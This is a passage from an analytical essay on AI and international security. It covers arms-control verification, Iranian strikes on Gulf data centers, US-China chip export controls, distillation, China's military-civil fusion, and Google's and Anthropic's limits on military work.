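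A government could try to prove its good intentions by giving up some military capability. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argued that states can do this safely only when offense and defense are distinguishable and neither has the advantage. Closing data centers would be harder than scrapping missiles because the government would also lose the income from their civilian use, and few governments would accept that loss to reassure a rival.

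### Why inspections may reveal too much

Inspectors could help rivals tell the difference, but states often refuse them. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why in *Dual Use Deception* (2023). Arms control requires enough information to detect cheating, but that information can also expose secrets unrelated to the agreement.

The need for information depends on distinguishability, which Vaynman and Volpe judge by whether the military and civilian versions of a technology differ in appearance, development and deployment, and by how long it takes to convert one into the other. The danger of revealing secrets depends on what they call integration, meaning how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. An inspector at a uranium plant learns little about a country's tanks, but one at a drone factory may learn about many other drones, including commercial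 ones whose designs foreign competitors would like to copy.

One study lists 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. It splits some of them into periods because their character changed, which gives 29 cases in four groups.

| | Easy to distinguish | Hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| Few uses | Long-range rockets after 1970: agreements with various kinds of checking | Nuclear technology: an agreement with intrusive inspections |
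| Many uses | Warships and aircraft: agreements that relied on spying or limited inspections | Cyber weapons, recent drones, space technology after 1970: no agreements |

They call the bottom right group the "dead zone". States there need intrusive inspections but can't afford what the inspectors would learn.

Ballistic missiles and space rockets were hard to tell apart in the early 1960s, but that changed within a decade. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles, but the Soviet space program used the same boosters and launch sites as the military. The Americans asked for extensive inspections of both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s missiles sat in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. American negotiators stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits. Better satellites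 helped, but Vaynman and Volpe cite a 1971 American intelligence estimate that stressed the growing differences between the rockets.

In space, by contrast, military and civilian technology became harder to tell apart. In the 1960s American analysts were confident that they could spot a weapon in orbit, so the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 did not need inspections. Later spacecraft could dock with a satellite either to repair it or to sabotage it. Commercial satellite services also spread through shipping, surveying and other industries, so there was more to lose from letting inspectors in. The Soviets repeatedly asked to put the American Space Shuttle on a list of banned anti-satellite weapons. The Americans said it was not a weapon but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to check. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the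 information revealed by inspections could create an unacceptable risk.

The superpowers signed a treaty on missiles in June 1979 while they were making no progress on satellites. This suggests that the technology contributed to that failure, even if worsening relations did too.

Inspection is tolerable when a technology is narrow, as the nuclear case shows. In 1967 West German officials feared that the Soviets would use international inspectors to steal industrial secrets about nuclear technology. They mentioned no risk to the rest of their armed forces, and they saw that inspections could reassure Moscow that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb.

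Vaynman and Volpe code 23 of their 29 cases as strongly supporting their theory. That figure somewhat overstates the support. They count the lack of any agreement on motor vehicles as strong support, but governments may never have had much reason to limit trucks. The detailed histories of rockets and satellites are better evidence than the overall count.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone. Civilian and military systems will probably look alike from the outside, and an inspector who examined the code could learn about every other product or weapon that used it. If they are right, a larger civilian market makes arms control harder because it gives states more places to hide military programs and gives companies and armies more secrets to protect.

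### Airliners and bombers in 1932

Governments faced a similar problem at the disarmament conference that opened in Geneva in 1932. Many wanted to limit or abolish bombers but feared that a country could give up its air force and then bomb its neighbors with airliners. In the League of Nations' *Memorandum Relating to the French Delegation's Proposals* (1932), the French wrote that fitting weapons to a civil aircraft was enough to make it a military one. They added that progress in civil aviation was driving air forces to race for greater numbers and power so that they would not fall behind.

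France proposed that only international bodies should own large transport aircraft. Member states would subsidize these bodies and share the orders for new planes, and international companies would fly the routes. The League of Nations could requisition the fleet. Countries could keep their own civil aircraft below a weight limit that the conference had yet to agree on. The Treaty of Versailles barred Germany from having an air force, but Germany had a strong civil aviation industry, and France had particular reason to want that industry under international control.

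The conference accepted the connection between airliners and bombers. In July it adopted a resolution that the parties would abolish air bombing against one another if they agreed on limits for military aircraft and regulation of civil ones. De Madariaga's *Report Submitted to the Bureau on the Question of Air Forces* (1932) proposed a committee to work out both. A British plan of 1933 also linked civil and military aviation. Anthony Eden, the British representative, argued that abolishing air forces required international control of civil aviation, and the American delegate replied that his country's geography made such control neither feasible nor desirable, according to the Press Association's *Regulation of Aviation*.

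Besides the problem of airliners, delegates could not agree on which military aircraft were offensive. The conference's Air Commission rejected, by 22 votes to 7, a German motion to class all military aviation as offensive, then decided that all air armaments could serve offensively to some extent (Wanganui Chronicle, *Air Armaments*, 1932). Britain also wanted to keep the right to bomb for "police purposes" in outlying regions, which caused an uproar among the delegates (*To Abolish Bombing*, 1933). Germany left the conference in October 1933. The Air Commission had last met that March, and by 1936 the British government saw no prospect of progress on supervising civil aviation (Hansard, 1936). Fear of converted airliners made an agreement on bombers harder to reach, but solving that problem would probably not have saved the conference.

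The episode also exposes a weakness in Vaynman and Volpe's data. They code civil and military fixed-wing aircraft as easy to distinguish from 1903 to 2020, but the diplomats of 1932 thought otherwise. The coding may be too coarse, or governments may have overestimated how well an airliner would perform as a bomber. The second possibility is just as troubling for the security dilemma, because governments act on what they believe they can distinguish. Aircraft did become more specialized, and international aviation rules later separated civil from military uses (Dumbacher 2025, *The Path of Most Resistance*), but those rules did not limit the number of bombers.

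### What general models change

Hickey, who works at OpenAI, applies Vaynman and Volpe's idea to foundation models, the large general models that developers can adapt to many tasks. Because a developer can easily adapt a customer-service model to analyze intelligence, a rival can't infer much from a model's original purpose. The finished model is also a fairly small file, which its owner can move unnoticed.

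Hickey rates distinguishability as very low for algorithms, low for data, low to medium for compute, medium for software and high for military hardware. He gives the example of Aegis, an American missile-defense system. In 2009 Vladimir Putin supported a deployment of it because it was too limited to be of much use against Russian missiles, which made the American aim of defending against Iran believable. More general software could weaken such signals, but fuel would still limit an interceptor's range.

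Hickey also suggests comparing improvements in civilian models with the resulting gains in military capability. If a 10 percent civilian gain produces a military gain of nearly 10 percent, a rival has good reason to treat every commercial release as a military advance. In 2024, he thought the ratio of military to civilian gains was low because models were unreliable and armed forces had barely adopted them. It has probably risen since, because the Department of War has widely adopted commercial chatbots. Hickey also expected militaries to rely mostly on older chips, which would have helped outsiders tell military compute from civilian compute. The Pentagon's plan to buy its own supercomputers suggests that its data centers will not rely mostly on older chips.

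He proposes four remedies, drawing on the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers:

- States could agree on red lines, such as a ban on models that can copy themselves.
- They could share test results, starting with allies and less sensitive subjects.
- They could use satellites, sensors and AI analysis to check compliance from a distance.
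- They could limit the weapons that models control instead of the models.

His most specific idea is a digital version of the Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory. Under the digital version, states would test each other's models, which can reveal what a model is able to do without revealing how its developer built it. But a state whose model could find a rival's mobile nuclear launchers would not want to share that result. Inspectors would also struggle to confirm which model a weapon was running, because its owner could replace the software after the inspection.

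Limits on weapons look more practical, since outsiders can often see and count weapons. They would also suit OpenAI, which could keep selling general models without restriction. OpenAI's interest doesn't make Hickey wrong, but governments should not expect a limit on drones to restrict an army's use of AI for planning or hacking.

### What outsiders can still count

Some of the physical equipment behind AI is hard to hide. Only one company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it has few customers. Training a leading model uses so much electricity and cooling that satellites and sensors can pick up signs of it. Epoch AI, a private group, has compared Chinese and American data centers, and governments with spy satellites should be able to do better.

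Counting a rival's computers doesn't show what they are used for. Even if monitors confirmed civilian use for 95 percent of American AI investment, the rest could pay for a very large military program. The civilian boom makes such a program easier to hide. A secret $10 billion military data center would be over 13 percent of a $75 billion industry but less than 1.5 percent of one that spends $730 billion a year. Monitors could still use a count to rule out a feared project if the rival lacks the compute for it.

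Rivals can also look at the uses of AI that governments declare, but this evidence is uneven because the United States publishes much more about its military AI than China does. Governments also disclose only what they are willing to admit, so a declaration can confirm that a program exists, but silence does not rule one out.

Vaynman and Volpe returned to the problem in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. They now propose that governments deliberately make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. Leading states and companies would form an "AI cartel" that would require military systems to carry watermarks or use distinct hardware or safety procedures. Companies might join because governments would pay more for approved products, or because they would otherwise lose access to valuable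 markets.

The plan's main attraction is that it doesn't ask anyone to stop building AI. Its weakness is that a government planning to cheat would leave the mark off, so rivals would still need some way to find unmarked systems. American policy is also moving in the opposite direction, since the military wants the newest commercial models within 30 days of their release and so is trying to use the same products as everyone else.

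In November 2025, Dumbacher doubted that traditional arms control would work for advanced AI. Past agreements relied on tests, quantities or uses that outsiders could see, and cooperation on information technologies has mostly been informal. No international agreement has restricted automation, although armed forces have used it since the Second World War. She thinks norms and regulation are likelier than treaties with inspectors.

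Rules about behavior would need less inspection. States could promise not to let AI launch attacks without human approval, or not to use it against hospitals. Vaynman and Volpe suggested rules like these in 2023, but acknowledged that other states could respond to a violation only after the damage was done. Such rules would therefore do little to reassure a government worried about a surprise attack.

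### Data centers as targets in the Gulf

On March 1, 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit Amazon data centers in the Gulf. Amazon said drones had "directly struck" two sites in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain, according to AFP's *Drones hit Amazon data centers, facility in Gulf amid US-Israel-Iran war* (2026). The damage disrupted banking, payments, ride sharing and food delivery.

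Iran may not have aimed at all three data centers. AFP noted that stray weapons had caused collateral damage in several Gulf cities. An analysis published by Georgia Tech treats the two strikes in the Emirates as the first deliberate wartime attack on commercial data centers but finds Iran's intent in Bahrain less clear. Iranian state media said that Iran had targeted the Bahrain site because it supported the US military (torre.news' *Amazon's Bahrain data center targeted by Iran for support of U.S. military* (2026)). But a government may claim that an accidental hit was planned, so the statement is better evidence of how Iran wanted to justify the damage than of what its drone operators intended. Two direct hits on separate sites in the Emirates are much harder to explain as accidents than the damage in Bahrain.

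A military connection to Iran's strikes on AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE was plausible but unproven. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE, threatened data centers* reports that the US military runs the unclassified version of Claude on Amazon's cloud. The military has not disclosed whether the strikes affected its work, and no public evidence shows that the damaged buildings were running military software. On March 31 Iranian state media threatened a longer list of American companies, including Microsoft, Google, Apple and Nvidia. American or Israeli forces also reportedly hit a data center in Tehran that month, according to NDTV's *Why Iran's Drone Strikes On Data Centres Signal A New War Frontier*.

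Iran may have wanted to put economic pressure on the Gulf states as much as to weaken American forces. Either way, having civilian customers did not protect the sites. A country under attack loses a great deal if it spares a site that turns out to help its enemy, so even a modest suspicion may be enough for it to strike.

Owners and governments now have reasons to harden data centers, hide them or surround them with air defenses. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller notes that such protection can discourage an attack on a country's AI industry, but that leaving the industry vulnerable might reassure a rival, and that a state can't fully do both. Air defenses would also make a commercial site look more like a military one.

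## Do trade ties restrain states, or become weapons?

Iran did little business with Amazon, so it could hit the company's data centers without losing a supplier or a customer. The United States and China depend on each other much more. American companies design the AI chips that Chinese developers most want, and Chinese refineries produce metals that American chip makers need. According to the restraint argument, ties like these give both governments a reason to avoid conflict because they make it expensive. Civilian customers pay for most of this trade, so they could be dampening the military rivalry without meaning to.

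### What each side would lose

Nvidia designs the leading AI chips, but TSMC makes them in Taiwan. A war over Taiwan could stop production for American cloud companies and for the Chinese companies that still buy or rent Nvidia's chips. American companies build products on Chinese open-weight models, and Chinese researchers have adapted American ones. The think tank MacroPolo found that in 2022, 38 percent of the leading AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degrees in China, about as many as had earned them in the United States. Separating the American and Chinese AI industries would be costly even without a war.

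Political scientists have long disagreed about whether trade ties keep the peace. Liberals argue that trade gives a state more to lose from war. Realists answer that dependence makes a state vulnerable, so it may try to seize the resources and markets it needs. Copeland (1996) noted in *Economic Interdependence and War* that each side can find periods of history that support it. Britain and Germany were among each other's best customers before 1914, but they still raced to build battleships and then went to war.

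Dale Copeland argues that trade calms a state that expects it to continue, while a dependent state that expects a cut-off has a reason to act before it weakens. *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict* (Snyder, 2015) reviews the book in which Copeland developed this theory. Japan, for example, relied on American oil for years without attacking the United States. After Washington cut off the oil in the summer of 1941, Japan's leaders decided to seize the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies and to attack the American fleet that might stop them.

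Suppose a country gains 10 a year from imported chips but would lose 20 if the supply stopped, because its companies depend on them. If it develops some chips of its own, it gains only 5 from trade but would lose only 4 in a cut-off. The government's choice depends on how likely it thinks a cut-off is.

| Chance that trade continues | Expected gain if fully dependent | Expected gain if partly self-reliant |
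|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 7 | 4.1 |
| 70 percent | 1 | 2.3 |
| 50 percent | −5 | 0.5 |

Once the risk of a trade cut-off exceeds about 24 percent, a country does better to become partly self-reliant by building its own chip industry, even if foreign chips are better. A break in trade then leaves it 9 worse off instead of 30, so trade restrains it much less.

### Chokepoints

In *Weaponized interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain why a government might fear a cut-off. They observe that global networks tend to grow unevenly, with a few hubs that have far more connections than the rest. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, and can deny a rival access, which they call the chokepoint effect.

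Farrell and Newman's main example is SWIFT, the Belgian-based system that banks use to send each other payment instructions. The United States used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist financing after 2001, and in 2012 American and European pressure led SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks. Farrell and Newman argue that a state can use a hub in these ways only if it has legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions that can use that authority.

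The United States and China each control some hubs of the AI supply chain. Nvidia is American, and the US claims legal authority over many foreign-made chips because their makers use American technology. China produces 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium and about 80 percent of the world's natural graphite, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

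Civilian demand created much of this leverage. Nvidia grew by selling to video gamers and then to cloud companies, and China came to dominate minerals by selling them cheaply to factories. The trade that liberals see as a reason for peace has also given the US and China ways to hurt each other.

### American chip controls from 2022 to 2025

On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. It said China could use such chips to develop weapons and speed up military decisions. The controls have always covered civilian buyers too. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the latest rule, describes the aim as limiting the compute that Chinese companies can get for frontier models, for both military and civilian purposes.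 A commercial model can soon be in use at a military headquarters, so the bureau had little reason to separate civilian from military uses.

Nvidia responded by designing slower chips for China, just within the limits. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the limits a year later, and Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to comply with the new ones. China, meanwhile, began to require export licenses for gallium and germanium. When the Biden administration widened the chip controls again in December 2024, Beijing banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States within a day.

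In January 2025 the outgoing administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses to export advanced chips to almost any country and to export the parameters of some closed models. Nvidia called it "unprecedented and misguided" and argued that it would waste America's technological advantage, as Semafor reported in *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). Allied governments also objected. In May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule.

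The same administration had just blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion of inventory and purchase commitments in one quarter, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied hard for a reversal. He argued that Washington overstated the security risk and that leaving the Chinese market would weaken American leadership in AI. In July the administration relented and allowed the sales in return for 15 percent of the revenue. But Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip, citing its own security concerns, according to Alleyne (2025), in *Trump Says the US Will ‘Referee’ Nvidia’s Chip Talks with China*.

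China's limits on rare earth exports may have contributed more to the reversal than Nvidia's lobbying. In April 2025 China restricted exports of seven rare earth elements, which go into magnets for cars and missiles, and it widened the restrictions in October. The pressure helped make Washington back down in the trade war. *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (The Business Times, 2026) describes a tacit bargain that the two governments reached after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, that October. China would keep minerals flowing, and the United States would hold off on new technology restrictions.

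This was a kind of restraint, but it came mostly from fear of retaliation, so it resembled deterrence more than the peaceful trade that liberals have in mind.

### The H200 and the rented data centers

In January 2026 the administration loosened the controls further. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for licenses to sell China the H200, a chip with more than six times the H20's rated processing power. The bureau said the change would help secure the national security benefits of American leadership in AI. The government was now using national security to justify allowing chip sales as well as refusing them.

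American civilian demand worked against Chinese civilian demand, because the bureau's conditions gave cloud companies at home the stronger claim to chips. An exporter must certify that sales to China won't delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity from chips for American users. Shipments to China can't exceed half of what American customers have received, so China can get at most a third of the two countries' combined total. The buyer must also screen its own customers and keep out military users.

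Banning sales to military users doesn't keep a trade purely civilian, because sales to civilians free up other supplies for the military. If a Chinese internet company buys H200s, it needs fewer of Huawei's chips, and the army can buy those instead. China's controls on minerals have the same problem. Suppose American civilian buyers need 90 tons of a metal, military contractors need 10, and suppliers outside China can provide 10. If China sells 90 tons to civilian buyers only, the contractors can buy everything the other suppliers produce. Such bans can still slow an army down, because changing suppliers takes time.

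By September 2026, US chip controls seemed to bother Beijing less. Neither government's summary of a summit in Washington mentioned them. *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported that Chinese suppliers were on course for nearly 80 percent of China's AI server market in 2026, while the foreign share was falling from 34 to 21 percent. Those figures understate China's dependence on foreign chips, because many Chinese companies had been renting American chips in other countries. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented foreign data centers would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7 percent.

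Renting had seemed legal because the bureau had held since 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, as Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains. On November 16, 2026, the bureau changed its position. Suppliers now need a license for advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know a data center will use them to provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at roughly 750 H100 or H200 chips. The rule also requires licenses for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of smuggling. In the rule, the bureau asserts that renting to Chinese companies had been illegal since 2023. According to The National Law Review's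 *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), this will probably surprise many of the companies involved.

The stated purpose was again national security, but a scandal strongly influenced the timing. Huang had resigned days earlier under scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of diverting Nvidia's chips to China. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* describes the rule as an attempt to calm the public outcry without antagonizing Beijing too much. The administration was also divided. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, as the bureau said when issuing it. Trump suggested that his commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to protect relations with China, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access*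 (2026). By November 23, Trump had helped Huang get his job back.

China threatened countermeasures but took no significant ones. On November 24 it extended its suspension of the minerals ban, though only until January 27, 2027. It kept a separate ban on selling dual-use goods to the American military, as Global Times reported in *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). The wider trade truce expires on January 10. The day after the extension, Washington announced plans for a 20 percent tariff on China, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

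Under Copeland's theory, this peace is fragile because neither government can count on the trade for more than a few weeks. Investors seem to have concluded what the calculation above would predict. When the November rule came out, shares in the Chinese AI developers MiniMax and Z.ai fell by more than 6 percent, while shares in SMIC, a Chinese chip maker, rose by as much as 9 percent.

### Did customers loosen the controls?

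Commercial pressure won concessions on the second-best chips, helping to bring back the H20 and open the way for the H200. It also helped to end the AI Diffusion Rule. Even the November rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that suggests products and videos, although the chips that run it can do other work. But lobbying has not opened China to Nvidia's best chips. Over four years, military concern has extended the controls to more products, more countries and more ways of getting compute, while customers have slowed that expansion and won exceptions.

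The concessions also did little to ease the military rivalry, since a government can sell chips to a rival's companies while arming against its forces. The administration agreed to consider H200 sales in the same year that it asked Congress for its huge increase in defense spending.

Huang argued for selling chips to China partly on strategic grounds, saying that Chinese developers who built on American chips would come to depend on the United States. GZERO Media objects that China already depends on these chips, as the smuggling shows, and is investing heavily in its own industry anyway. China can do both because its companies want the best chips available today, while its government wants to be safe from a cut-off in five years. Each new American restriction gives the companies more reason to share the government's concern.

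Successful US chip export controls would also reduce what China stands to lose in a war over Taiwan. If Chinese AI developers could still buy freely from TSMC, a war that stopped its factories would be a disaster for them. The more the United States shuts them out, the more the loss would fall on American companies alone. Chip supplies would probably be a minor consideration in Beijing's decision about whether to go to war, but the controls weaken one of the few commercial reasons for restraint where a war is most likely.

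### Three weeks without two models

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department applied export controls to AI models themselves, ordering Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 amid concern that military intelligence services in China, Russia and elsewhere could misuse advanced models. Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers, including Americans, to make sure it complied. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the company later told investors such orders could recur and significantly harm its reputation.

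The restrictions immediately put military concerns ahead of civilian demand, but the government lifted them within three weeks. On June 26 it let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to some trusted American organizations, and on June 30 it removed all the controls. In return the company agreed to look for security risks, work with officials on future releases and report malicious activity, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*.

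A closed model is an almost perfect chokepoint because its owner can cut off every user in a day, whereas a chip that has reached China stays there. The owner can also see how customers use the model, so Anthropic's promise to report malicious activity gives the government some of the panopticon effect too. Foreign customers may have learned that they can lose access to an American model overnight. In *Diffuse and Democratize*, Masoud (2026) warns that countries without reliable access to American technology will get it elsewhere. Masoud cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's point that no great power has monopolized a general-purpose technology. Britain tried to stop its steam engineers from emigrating during the industrial revolution, but many left anyway.

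### Copying and borrowing

AI companies can lose their advantage through sales as well as theft. A developer can collect a stronger model's answers as an ordinary customer and train its own model on them, a method called distillation. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

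Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. Reuters reported in November, citing an unnamed American official, that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. American leverage depends on which account is right. If the official is right, China's progress depends on continued access to American models, and blocking the accounts would slow it. If distillation is only one factor, American companies would lose some customers by blocking them, and China would slow down much less. In either case, a company with hundreds of millions of users can hardly hide its model's answers from every competitor, so a large civilian market makes copying easier.

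Some American companies also depend on Chinese AI. On November 20 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, which are cheap and easy to adapt. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples. The chairs called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models.

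Open-weight models make a poor chokepoint, though. Beijing can't switch off a model that Airbnb has already downloaded, or watch how Airbnb uses it on its own computers. It could order Chinese developers to stop releasing new versions, and American companies would then have to find another supplier or gradually fall behind. A hidden flaw in the model would be more dangerous, because cutting off trade would not remove it. The chairs' warning is more persuasive where a flaw could do great harm, such as in power grids or at military suppliers, than for a food-delivery app.

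By Copeland's reasoning, American companies' use of Chinese models should restrain Washington a little more. But the chairs tried to end the companies' dependence on those models, and Beijing reacted in much the same way to its dependence on American chips.

### Military-civil fusion and AI Plus

Much of the American suspicion of Chinese companies comes from China's policy of military-civil fusion, which aims to remove the barriers between the civilian economy and the armed forces so that the same companies, universities and laboratories can serve both. Xi made it a national strategy in 2015 and two years later set up a commission, with himself as chairman, to direct it. The policy allows the army to buy from private companies that once had no access to defense contracts, and allows civilian products to use military research. Chinese officials have used the phrase less since about 2020, probably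 in part because it attracted American sanctions, but they still promote the idea under other names.

China's AI Plus program is much more clearly civilian. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to spread AI through six areas: science, industry, consumer goods, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The plan aims for adoption of smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030.

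People who think China mainly wants economic gains from AI can point to its slow adoption of new technology, which AI Plus is supposed to fix. In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) told a Senate committee that China was much better at inventing technology than at spreading it. On a global index of innovation, he calculated that China's average rank was 13.8 on measures of invention, close to the American 11.9, but 47.2 on measures of diffusion, against 26.9 for the United States. In 2018 American companies used cloud computing at more than twice the Chinese rate. With factories that are slow to adopt technology and an aging population, China's government has plenty of reason to promote AI even without military aims.

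Some of Ding's testimony is out of date. He put Chinese language models years behind the best American ones, but the gap is now months. GZERO Media even places China ahead of the United States in bringing AI into industry and government. Ding also cautioned that his argument was about long-run economic growth and applied less to military power, where being the first state to invent something may matter more.

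People who see a military purpose have evidence too. China's armed forces have made what they call "intelligentized" warfare a goal of their modernization. New America cites the 2017 national AI plan for its civilian breadth, but the plan also has a section on military-civil fusion. Because the plan covers both, quoting one part of it doesn't settle the question.

The two aims are hard to separate because the same investment serves both. If millions of engineers learn to use AI through AI Plus, some of them will work for the army or its suppliers. A rival therefore needs to know how much of China's civilian industry the army can use, rather than which aim matters more to Xi.

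### How far fusion works in practice

The policy has been weaker in practice than on paper. State-owned arms makers have contracts to protect, secrecy rules keep newcomers out, and a successful private company can usually earn more from civilian customers. Xi's decision to set up a commission suggests that an order from Beijing was not enough to overcome these obstacles.

Procurement records show partial success. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the Chinese military awarded in 2023 and 2024. State-owned defense companies and their institutes remained the leading suppliers, but private companies and civilian universities also won a significant share. The records leave out secret contracts and reveal little about how the military uses what it buys.

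The United States has no policy called "military-civil fusion", as China does, but the Pentagon's rapid adoption of commercial models has taken it a long way in the same direction. China publishes too little for a fair comparison. Still, an official in Beijing could easily conclude that American fusion is more advanced than China's, and that it works through contracts and salaries with little compulsion.

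Trade can restrain fusion directly. A Chinese company that buys American chips or sells abroad risks losing its chips and its foreign customers if it works for the army, because the Commerce Department can put it on the Entity List, a blacklist that cuts it off from American technology. In January 2025 the department listed Zhipu, now known as Z.ai, for allegedly helping to modernize China's military, which the company disputed. Z.ai went on to produce the best open-weight model for cyber tasks. The threat of listing deters only companies that still have access to American technology. The November rule cuts off Chinese companies' access to rented chips whether or not they have military customers, so a company that turned down the army to protect its supply now has less reason to keep doing so.

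## Do commercial customers make AI companies a brake on military use?

An American AI company does not risk being blacklisted for working with its own country's armed forces, but it may have other reasons to refuse. Civilian customers provide most of its income, so losing a defense contract would do it little financial harm. Civilian demand would therefore dampen military competition if enough companies chose to refuse military work. Google turned down some military work in 2018 and Anthropic did so in 2026, but the Pentagon found other suppliers both times.

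### What a company weighs

Defense work brings in little money by the standards of the largest AI companies. In July 2025 the Pentagon hired Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI for national security missions, as Albon reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (2025). Anthropic's agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years. A contract also gives a company some influence over how officials use and regulate AI. It may bring less data than one would expect, since Anthropic can't see what the military types into its models, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

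But AI companies also have commercial reasons to limit military work. Engineers who object may leave for a competitor. A model that contributes to a mistaken strike could bring bad publicity and perhaps lawsuits. Foreign customers may worry that a supplier will put its government's wishes ahead of theirs. *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (Bego, 2026), a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, gives the example of the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor, who reportedly lost access to email and other cloud services after American sanctions.

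If nothing else mattered, a company would refuse defense work whenever accepting it cost more per year than the work was worth. For Anthropic, the work was worth at most $100 million a year, and a company of its size could lose that much if a few large customers or a small research team left.

But a government can also punish a refusal. If the punishment would cost the company P and has probability q, the company now refuses only if C is greater than D + qP. Anthropic told the court that the government's measures could cost it "multiple billions of dollars" of revenue in 2026. If P is $2 billion and q is 25 percent, accepting has to cost the company more than $600 million a year before it refuses. The threat then gives the Pentagon five times as much leverage as the contract does.

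### Google's pledge on weapons

Google's part in Project Maven became public in March 2018. About 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to stay out of the business of war, and around a dozen resigned. In June, Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. Days later its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published AI principles that ruled out work on weapons or on surveillance that violated international norms. Google would still work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

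Google gave up little money. According to internal emails that The Intercept reported at the time, the work was projected to grow from $15 million to $250 million a year. Even the higher figure was less than 0.2 percent of the $137 billion in revenue that Google's parent, Alphabet, had that year. Losing machine-learning engineers would have hurt Google more. Civilian demand helped the protesters because it made the contract unimportant to Google and gave the engineers plenty of other places to work.

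In February 2025 Google removed the pledge. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained in a blog post that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. They wanted companies and governments with shared values to build AI that, among other things, supports national security. In its new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law but doesn't rule out weapons.

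Google's managers limited military work in 2018 because they were afraid of losing employees, not simply because the company didn't need the money. Alphabet's revenue had grown to $350 billion by the time Google dropped its pledge in 2025, but its employees had lost some of their leverage. The company laid off about 12,000 people in 2023 and fired around 50 the next year after protests against a cloud contract with Israel. The war in Ukraine had also made defense work more respectable. OpenAI had dropped its general ban on military use in January 2024, and Meta had opened Llama to American defense agencies that November, days after Reuters reported on ChatBIT.

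### Anthropic's two limits

American intelligence and defense agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. The terms allowed military users to analyze foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits were in force when the Department of War gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after an 18-month review.

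In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the department began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department wanted Anthropic to drop every limit and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its limits but kept the two on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include a clause allowing any lawful use.

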